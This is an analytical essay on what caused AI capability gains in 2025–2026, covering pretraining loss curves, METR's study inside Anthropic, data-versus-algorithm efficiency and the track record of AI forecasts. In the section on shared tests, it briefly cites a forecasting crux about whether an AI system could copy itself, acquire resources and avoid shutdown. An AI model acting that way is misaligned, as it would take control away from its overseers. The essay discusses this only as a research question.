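A better model supports the case for scaling only if scale made it better. Suppose a laboratory trains two models with the same compute, and the later one does much better because engineers chose its training data more carefully. That result supports the view that progress will continue, but it doesn't show what ten times the compute would do. In the forecaster's example, a strong model counted for less when she saw an even chance that the release didn't really test scale. Not knowing what caused an improvement weakens the evidence in the same way.

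Laboratories usually change several things between releases. They may use more compute, better algorithms, better data and more post-training, and they now also use AI to do some of the research. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess at the mix of changes. In November and December, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published pretraining losses, and METR published a study of what had sped up progress inside Anthropic.

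### What ten times the compute should do

The scaling law predicts how much more compute alone would reduce the loss. With the refitted constants, the Chinchilla model's loss of 1.974 consists of a floor of 1.817 and 0.157 that scaling can reduce. If a developer uses ten times the compute and divides it evenly between a larger model and more data, each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. The penalties for limited size and limited data each fall to about two-thirds of what they were. For size, the factor is 10^(−0.35/2) ≈ 0.67.

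| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Removable loss | Total loss | Fall since the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by less than 3%. (The original constants give a slightly larger drop, of 0.067.) A developer who reports a bigger drop than this either used more than ten times the compute or also improved something else.

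These losses come from general text, so they can't be compared directly with losses that OpenAI measured on its own code. The proportion may carry over roughly, in which case ten times the compute would remove about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses, going back to GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate them. A model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token in the test set, averaged over all the tokens. Negating the loss and taking the exponential gives a typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean), which is easier to picture.

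| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

A model makes this prediction for every token it writes, so small differences add up over a long piece of work.

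In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it. But OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the exact date of the break and the exact slope after it are uncertain.

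The figure of 0.022 a year also averages over a very uneven period. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Zvi points out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Improvement in pretraining resumed with GPT-5.3.

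GPT-5 came out during the flat stretch, so neither its high benchmark scores nor its supposed weakness had much to do with better pretraining, and neither is good evidence about bigger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, also seen as a disappointment in 2025, looks better in hindsight because its loss was well below that of the models OpenAI released during the rest of that year and about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

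But GPT-4.5's loss seems to have fallen less than the formula predicts. The model used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If that was a third of the removable loss, GPT-4's loss was about 0.10 above the floor, which puts the floor at about 0.81. OpenAI has since reached 0.76, so the floor can be no higher than that, and GPT-4.5's loss should have fallen by at least 0.05. The shortage of code in its training data could explain the shortfall, since the test set is made of code, and so could the differences between code and the text used to derive the formula. Mark Chen's claim that the model matched OpenAI's own projection may still be true, because OpenAI would have used its own constants.

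### A flat curve, then a steep one

In a footnote to its post, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. It also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI did not say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute, the split that matters most for the scaling debate.

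The long flat stretch need not mean that pretraining research had stalled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold, and a study led by Gundlach estimated about threefold. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer could match GPT-4's loss almost three years later with about a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI may therefore have used its better methods to make models cheaper to train and run rather than to lower their loss.

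OpenAI's limited supply of chips was a reason not to scale up pretraining as fast as the old GPT pattern called for. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he estimated OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run that followed the pattern would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. Josh You thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. He considered a hundredfold larger model every two years unrealistic, since capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since capacity would have to grow about fivefold each year.

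If this is what happened, a return to larger runs would have delivered several years of accumulated improvements at once. The curve would then turn sharply downward even if researchers were finding new methods no faster than before. Extending the steep line far into the future would also be a mistake, because a developer can get those accumulated improvements only once. I know of no published figure that confirms or rules out this explanation, and OpenAI could settle it by publishing the compute used for each point.

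### Problems with the measurement

The three efficiency estimates and the loss curve all plot progress against time. Raschka reads the curve as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing, but he would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis. Without it, the falling loss could reflect either good returns to scale or poor returns that OpenAI overcame by using enormous amounts of compute.

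The unknown floor makes this worse. Suppose that loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80, roughly the distance between OpenAI's models of late 2025 and its recent ones. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the removable loss, and nothing else improves, the compute needed depends heavily on where the floor is:

| Lowest possible loss on the test set | Extra compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.80 |
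|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times |
| 0.7 | about 50 times |

So even someone who knew that OpenAI had used ten times the compute couldn't say whether compute explained the whole fall. With a floor of 0.5, the extra compute would more than account for the fall, but with a floor of 0.7, better methods would have to account for much of it.

Tokenizers cause a different problem, because loss is an average per token and tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 270. The loss is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and 1.00 if it cuts it into 270 longer ones, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. Larger vocabularies usually produce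 fewer, longer tokens, so an uncorrected series would probably understate the progress after GPT-4. That would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

OpenAI took the test set from its own codebase and admits that it is small. Every model is tested on the same files, so an unlucky choice of files would affect them all and is unlikely to produce a steady decline in loss. A change in the training data is more worrying. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things that pretraining teams adjust, and raising that share would lower a model's loss on code more than its loss on legal or medical writing. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

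Microsoft provided a partial check by testing its own MAI-2 Base model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission, and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said this was close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the figures were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. A similar loss from a second developer makes it less likely that the fall is due to something peculiar to OpenAI's training. But both companies may have trained on more code, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of text.

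Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers should report bits per byte, which is the total error divided by the length of the original file in bytes. If the file in the example above had 1,000 bytes, both tokenizers would give about 0.39 bits per byte. The companies would also need a shared test set. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set, but that is a special case.

### Gains that loss doesn't register

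Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and it falls over time too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Mint, Pachocki concedes the same limit and lists step-by-step reasoning as the main example of an advance that greatly increases ability without lowering loss.

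Kaplan's comparison with Anthropic's in-house capabilities index shows how large these gains can be. IT之家 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher.

o3, which had reasoning training, beat GPT-4o by 22 points, about twice the 10-point gain of GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4.5 may also have had better post-training than GPT-4o, and a better base model might have gained more from the reasoning training. It also doesn't show that scaling was unimportant, since reinforcement learning uses compute and reasoning models use more of it whenever they answer a question. The evidence counts against pretraining as the main source of progress in those years, but compute could still account for much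 of the gain if scaling includes reinforcement learning and inference as well as pretraining.

Kaplan raised this because Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on losses that they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a measure becomes easier to manipulate once people use it as a target, and that limits on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first warning matters to forecasters because losses published in 2026 may be more trustworthy than later ones. A company close to an agreed limit would have a reason to choose a test that makes its loss look higher.

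He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and many used far less. Under the old GPT pattern, GPT-5's generation would have used about 10^27, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4. Most of those Claude models therefore had less than about ten times GPT-4's compute, but they could do far more. The extra compute can explain only part of that improvement. However, the exceptions may include Anthropic's strongest models.

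### When benchmark scores sped up

If compute, post-training and AI-assisted research affect progress at different times, the date of an acceleration can help identify its cause. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat on both dates, so better pretraining at OpenAI is a poor explanation. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Either the estimate is off by a few months or something else had already begun to help.

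Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more carefully. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. They then checked how well each curve predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

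On every measure except WeirdML V2, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate of growth.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. That fits the idea that post-training improved the particular skills developers trained. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so progress may not have accelerated as much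 on work that computers can't check.

Even if we can date a break in a trend accurately, the date can't tell us which of several causes produced it if they all began around the same time. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, and their models began writing out their reasoning.

The 2026 fall in loss is harder to see in benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier as rising in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In data up to the start of September 2026, the rise had not sped up again, although OpenAI's loss had been falling seven times faster since February. One possible reason is that the index had barely begun to include OpenAI's models with a loss below 0.8, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was still around 0.82. Another is that the frontier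 includes every company's models, and OpenAI may just have been catching up in pretraining. The distance between two ECI scores also depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a straight line doesn't guarantee that ability is growing steadily.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's study, published in November 2026, had far better data than outsiders normally get. According to passages that Zvi quotes, Anthropic let the researchers see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, training compute, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. The researchers also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic provided two employees who met with them often and did some of the analysis.

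The researchers compared how fast scores on Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their overall estimate is that the pace doubled, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which matters for the same reason as in Epoch AI's tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but compute could still have mattered. If compute grew at the same yearly rate before and after October 2025, it could have driven much of the progress in both periods without causing any of the acceleration.

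The estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration refers to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not to all of its current progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then account for about 38% of current progress (0.72/1.9). If the new pace were only 1.3 times the old one, AI's share would be 18%, and if it were 3 times, the share would be 53%.

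The 80% figure is a judgement, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. Staff said in interviews and surveys that AI helped them enormously, which METR found consistent with a doubled pace but hard to interpret. People are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Anthropic told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from fully autonomous work. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so AI's share may have grown during the year. Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of the result.

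METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would block further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only what kind of access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. Readers can check the argument from benchmark scores, at least in outline, but they have to trust METR about the causes.

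In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a more cautious estimate, a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. The card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's 1.9 came from adding newer internal models. These figures are compatible, since 1.5 is the bottom of METR's interval, but the estimate depends heavily on a few recent models.

A few days after METR's report, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold in its safety policy for speeding up AI research. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks Anthropic couldn't say this with confidence given METR's findings. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though Zvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. The disagreement is again partly about attribution. Measuring how fast a company is progressing is easier than working out how much of that speed is due to AI, and working out how much is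 due to one model is harder still.

METR's conclusion also differs from OpenAI's explanation of its own loss curve, in which automation plays a minor role. Both could be right, because METR studied the benchmark scores of Anthropic's finished models, while OpenAI was explaining pretraining loss. AI may so far be more useful for improving reinforcement learning than for designing pretraining runs, but neither company has released enough information to test this.

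### Separating algorithms from data

Researchers often call all efficiency gains algorithmic progress, but some come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing losses on one fixed text would have been unfair to models trained on different data.

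Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 44 times more efficient, or 1.9 times a year, well below the usual estimates of around three times a year. Part of the difference may come from the laboratories' unpublished methods, and part from the experiment's small scale. The largest models in the study used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of GPT-4's compute.

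Patel and Han give reasons why their result might not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful data filtering. Large models can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and if developers filter too strictly, they have to repeat the same data many times, which hurts performance. Many improvements also do nothing for efficiency at small scale, but let developers use more compute by keeping huge training runs from failing or running out of memory.

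That last point makes it hard to give each cause its own share. Suppose a model scores 100. With ten times the compute and the old methods it would score 104, with new methods and the old compute it would score 106, and with both it would score 116. Compute is worth 4 points if the developer adds it first and 10 if the developer adds it last. Both answers are right, because 6 of the 16 points appear only when the developer makes both changes. Such interactions were small in Patel and Han's experiments, where the separate effects of data and model explained 88% of the variation in scores. But Patel and Han did not measure the interaction with compute at the frontier.

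AI-assisted research is even harder to treat as a separate cause, since it works through the others. If an AI agent finds a better way to filter data, the gain will look like it came from better data. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could be particularly good at this, because they can try many versions and measure the results. The agents also run on compute, so if a company stopped increasing the compute in its training runs but got better models by spending more on agents, people would disagree about whether that counted as scaling.

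### Data that would apportion the gains

Laboratories could answer much of this with experiments that they already run in some form, or with records that they already keep:

| Possible cause | What would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Compute | Several models of different sizes, built with one recipe and one data mix, with the compute for each |
| Algorithms | Old and new training methods compared at the same compute on the same data, at more than one scale |
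| Data | Old and new data compared with the same model and compute, and losses on several kinds of text |
| Post-training | The same base model with old and new post-training, tested at several levels of inference compute |
| AI-assisted research | Similar research projects assigned at random to teams with and without the latest models |

Publishing the compute used for each point on the loss curve would be the easiest step. It would show whether the drop in loss in 2026 followed the trend from earlier models. Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning would show how spending was divided between them.

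The experiment on AI-assisted research would be the hardest to arrange. Few companies would make half their teams work without their best tools while competing with other labs, and teams without AI might still benefit from discoveries by teams that had it. A company could instead withhold only the newest model from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks. That would measure the value of one upgrade rather than of AI as a whole, but it would be better evidence than asking researchers how much faster they think AI makes them.

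## Forecasts and tests fixed in advance

Almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. A forecast written down beforehand can turn out wrong, so it is better evidence of whether the forecaster understands what drives progress. Developers can forecast an unfinished model's loss quite accurately, but they have had much less success forecasting its abilities.

### What small models reveal about large ones

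The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models, measured their losses on its own code and fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the model's final loss, without using any results from that run. The actual final loss was very close to the prediction.

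OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, OpenAI found roughly this relationship:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

As an illustration, suppose the left side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 14%. If k is 0.1, a thousand times the compute halves the left side to 1 and raises the typical pass rate to about 37%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

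The method works only if the small models can already solve the problems occasionally. Very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, so OpenAI fitted the curve to problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore forecast how fast an existing ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear.

Trends in ability can also reverse. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so someone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

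### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, researchers were already arguing about whether new abilities appear in language models without warning. The BIG-bench project had brought together 450 researchers, who assembled 204 tasks for the models. Quanta Magazine's *Vznikající schopnosti velkých jazykových modelů jsou přeludem*, an article in Czech translation, reports that larger models did steadily better on most tasks, but on some, performance stayed near zero as models grew and then jumped. A paper that August called such abilities "emergent" and argued that they were surprising and unpredictable.

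Three Stanford researchers replied that the jumps came from how people measured the models. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, and so can a test with too few questions. For example, a model that can solve one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A model ten times better has a 37% chance of scoring zero, and one a hundred times better will get about ten questions right. The ability improved tenfold each time, but a chart of the scores would seem to show a sudden jump.

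The Stanford researchers accepted that large models can do things small ones can't. Their argument makes it more plausible that a sensitive enough test could be used to forecast an ability. But the forecaster has to think of the right test before the ability appears, and a score that rises smoothly may not measure what users need. A programmer usually needs the whole program to work, so partial credit for almost correct programs can rise for years before the model becomes useful.

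### Pachocki's forecast of new abilities

OpenAI's latest figures have not solved this problem. Pachocki concedes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, says more bluntly that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

Pachocki's forecast of more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 could be tested soon. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of 0.76. Loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, according to the line Cotra and Denain fitted. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. However, the fall could slow, and the limits Pachocki wants companies to adopt could delay a model with a loss that low.

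The forecast would also be hard to prove wrong, because Pachocki doesn't say what the abilities will be. A model with a loss of 0.69 will almost certainly do something that earlier models couldn't, and people could call that transformative. He could make the forecast much more informative by listing ten tasks that today's models fail and giving the probability that a model in that range will do each one. If he were badly wrong about the tasks, the general link between loss and ability might still hold, but it would be of little use for forecasting AGI.

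### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project made more specific forecasts and has revised them several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* by estimating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a change the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. By July 2026, new data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

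| Date in 2026 | What the forecasters concluded |
|---|---|
| February | Measured progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July | Measured progress was closer to 75% of the scenario's pace |
| August | Forecasts became slightly earlier |
| November | AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario, and a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 |

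The 65% depends partly on how the forecasters combined their results. If each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category of prediction before combining the categories, and they think the higher figures are a worse guide. Their grades are still a fairly good record, because they chose the predictions before the results were known and published a score that made them look too optimistic.

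The April change is less impressive as a response to evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because new models had kept to the faster trend. But Kokotajlo also changed his requirement for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and someone equally impressed by the model could have left the requirement alone.

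By August, the group had more doubts about this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it isn't clear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. They added two other ways to forecast when one will arrive, one based on revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. For the second, they estimate how quickly the gain in speed doubles, where engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI have a gain of 0.5.

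Then METR published its estimate of progress at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Kokotajlo had given this acceleration less than a 4% chance. That alone doesn't refute him, since a forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect one to happen. But a rival who had given it a 30% chance would deserve more than seven times as much credit for the result. The group itself responded by looking for mistakes in its model.

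The new forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them rely on METR's estimate of AI's contribution or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecasts would be too early.

Zvi thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. He asks what anyone expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. His criticism is fair to anyone who expected the report to show a large speed-up, but less fair to forecasters who distrusted the companies' claims and changed their minds when outsiders confirmed them.

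*AI 2027* therefore overestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and, if METR is right, underestimated AI's effect on research in late 2026. Both can be true because benchmark progress and AI's effect on research are measured differently. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which Naam uses against the scenario, suggest slower progress. None of these measurements tests the scenario's main prediction about what happens after AI takes over most of the research.

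### Expert panels and Metaculus

Few forecasters have a record as detailed as this one. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast for 2047 can't be scored for decades, and until then people can check only the forecasters' predictions about earlier events.

Forecasters often underestimated those events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave about 9%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

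The institute now runs a regular panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the medians would be later, because they would also account for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

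That is a good reason to move the panel's benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move its AGI dates by the same proportion. An expert may have been wrong about how soon models would win mathematics medals but right that such medals have little to do with doing most jobs. Someone who learns that models won gold much sooner than expected but still couldn't do most jobs might reasonably treat medals as a weaker sign of AGI than before.

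Survey answers also depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. In the large survey of AI researchers behind the 2047 estimate, that date moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The move towards earlier dates is therefore clearer than any particular date.

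The Metaculus forecast seems to contradict that move. In late July 2026, its median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. In 2024 the median had usually been 2026 or 2027, so it moved later while test scores rose greatly. One explanation is the passage of time. Suppose forecasters think the question has the same chance of resolving each year, with a median wait of three years. If a year passes and it hasn't resolved, the median wait is still three years, so the date moves a year later even though nobody has become more pessimistic.

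The question's rules could also explain the later median. They require a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on a reading test and on school mathematics, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers have little reason to run these tests on a new model, so forecasters have to predict when somebody will show that a system meets the conditions. That could be long after a system is first able to meet them. The later median is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed, and it would also be a mistake to treat the question resolving soon as good evidence that AGI is near.

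### When two sides look for a shared test

People who disagree about AI could try to agree on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a study published in 2024. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100. The "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

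The participants worked together to find cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. Neither side changed its forecasts much during the study. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

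Even a good test usually closes only a small part of a gap on average, so this is less of a failure than it sounds. In the earlier example, a model had a 30% chance of learning an unfamiliar job if scaling suffices and about a 2% chance if it doesn't. Suppose a supporter puts 70% on "scaling suffices" and a critic puts 20%.

| | Supporter | Critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
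| If the model succeeds | 97% | 79% | 18 points |
| If the model fails | 63% | 15% | 47 points |

Failure is much more likely, so the supporter expects the test to narrow the gap to 41 points on average and the critic expects 45. Each expects their own view to stay the same on average and the other's to move towards it. The test would still be well worth running, because a success would remove most of the disagreement.

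The institute's result applies to timelines only indirectly, because two people could agree on when AGI will arrive and disagree about whether it will be dangerous. But the two groups were much closer about the next thousand years than about this century. Over that longer period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute about this century may therefore have been about speed. If so, the study suggests that timeline disputes will also be hard to settle with a single question that resolves within a few years.

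A debate in an online forum in early 2025 shows how people can at least narrow such a dispute. One participant asked a sceptic whether it would matter if, by January 2027, AI made OpenAI's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. He gave this about a 20% chance and suspected that it wouldn't change the sceptic's mind about AGI by 2030. After a long exchange, they agreed on two cruxes. One was whether scaling up present methods could automate most software engineering at AI companies. The other was whether cheap, very fast engineering would greatly speed up AI research. Both are easier to investigate than the date of AGI, and METR's study of Anthropic already bears on the second.

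### Bets and warning signs

A bet fixes the question and gives each side a reason to be careful, and its odds reveal something about what each side believes. In their bet on ten tasks, Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. At those stakes, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. Marcus could have accepted the bet while thinking that AI would probably do the tasks, so a narrow defeat would be only weak evidence against his judgement, whereas a defeat for Brundage would count more heavily against Brundage's.

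Some bets are easier to settle but less relevant to when AGI will arrive. In May 2026, a sceptic offered to bet $20, also for charity, that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Revenue would pass that level if it kept growing as it had over the previous three years. Accounts can settle the bet, but a company could earn $200 billion from AI that is useful and still far from general. The sceptic had already argued that revenue growth isn't evidence of approaching AGI, and so could lose the bet without having to change that view.

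Lists of indicators cover more developments than a bet. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, published a list in January 2025 to help people tell a fast path to AGI from a slow one. His signs of a fast path included AI doing work that doesn't fit neatly into a chat, becoming harder to trick, and pursuing goals for long periods on the open internet. These signs are worth watching because they involve abilities that exam questions don't test. But they are matters of degree, so by late 2026 people could agree that agents had improved at all three and still disagree about whether they had improved enough.

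A written record can show how much someone learned from a release. Newman says he drafted the observations in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* a couple of weeks before GPT-5 came out and changed none of them afterwards. He took this as a sign of how uneventful the model was, but many of the observations may also have been too general for any single model to contradict. For example, one was that current AI isn't AGI but that he doesn't know exactly what is missing.

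Sarma and colleagues propose signs with clearer thresholds. They say people who assume a long timeline would need to reconsider if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first is a long way off at OpenAI, whose agents still need help with most research tasks of four to eight hours. The second could be closer, but companies would first have to agree on what "substantially automated" means and how to count research. A company that counted tasks might report a much higher figure than one that counted the hours people would need to do them.

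### A sample test for the next model

A good test of the next frontier model would combine the best parts of these forecasts, and it should begin before the developer trains the model. The developer would register the run with an outside evaluator, so that it couldn't quietly drop a disappointing model or give it a more modest name. It would then use smaller runs to predict a range for the new model's loss on several kinds of text kept out of training. A second prediction, for a model trained with the old model's methods and the new model's compute, would show how much of any improvement to expect from compute alone.

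The developer would also state how much compute it planned to use for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and afterwards report how much it used. If the test is about scaling, both sides should agree beforehand on a minimum increase, such as ten times the last model's pretraining compute. A smaller run would void the test, whether the model turned out strong or weak.

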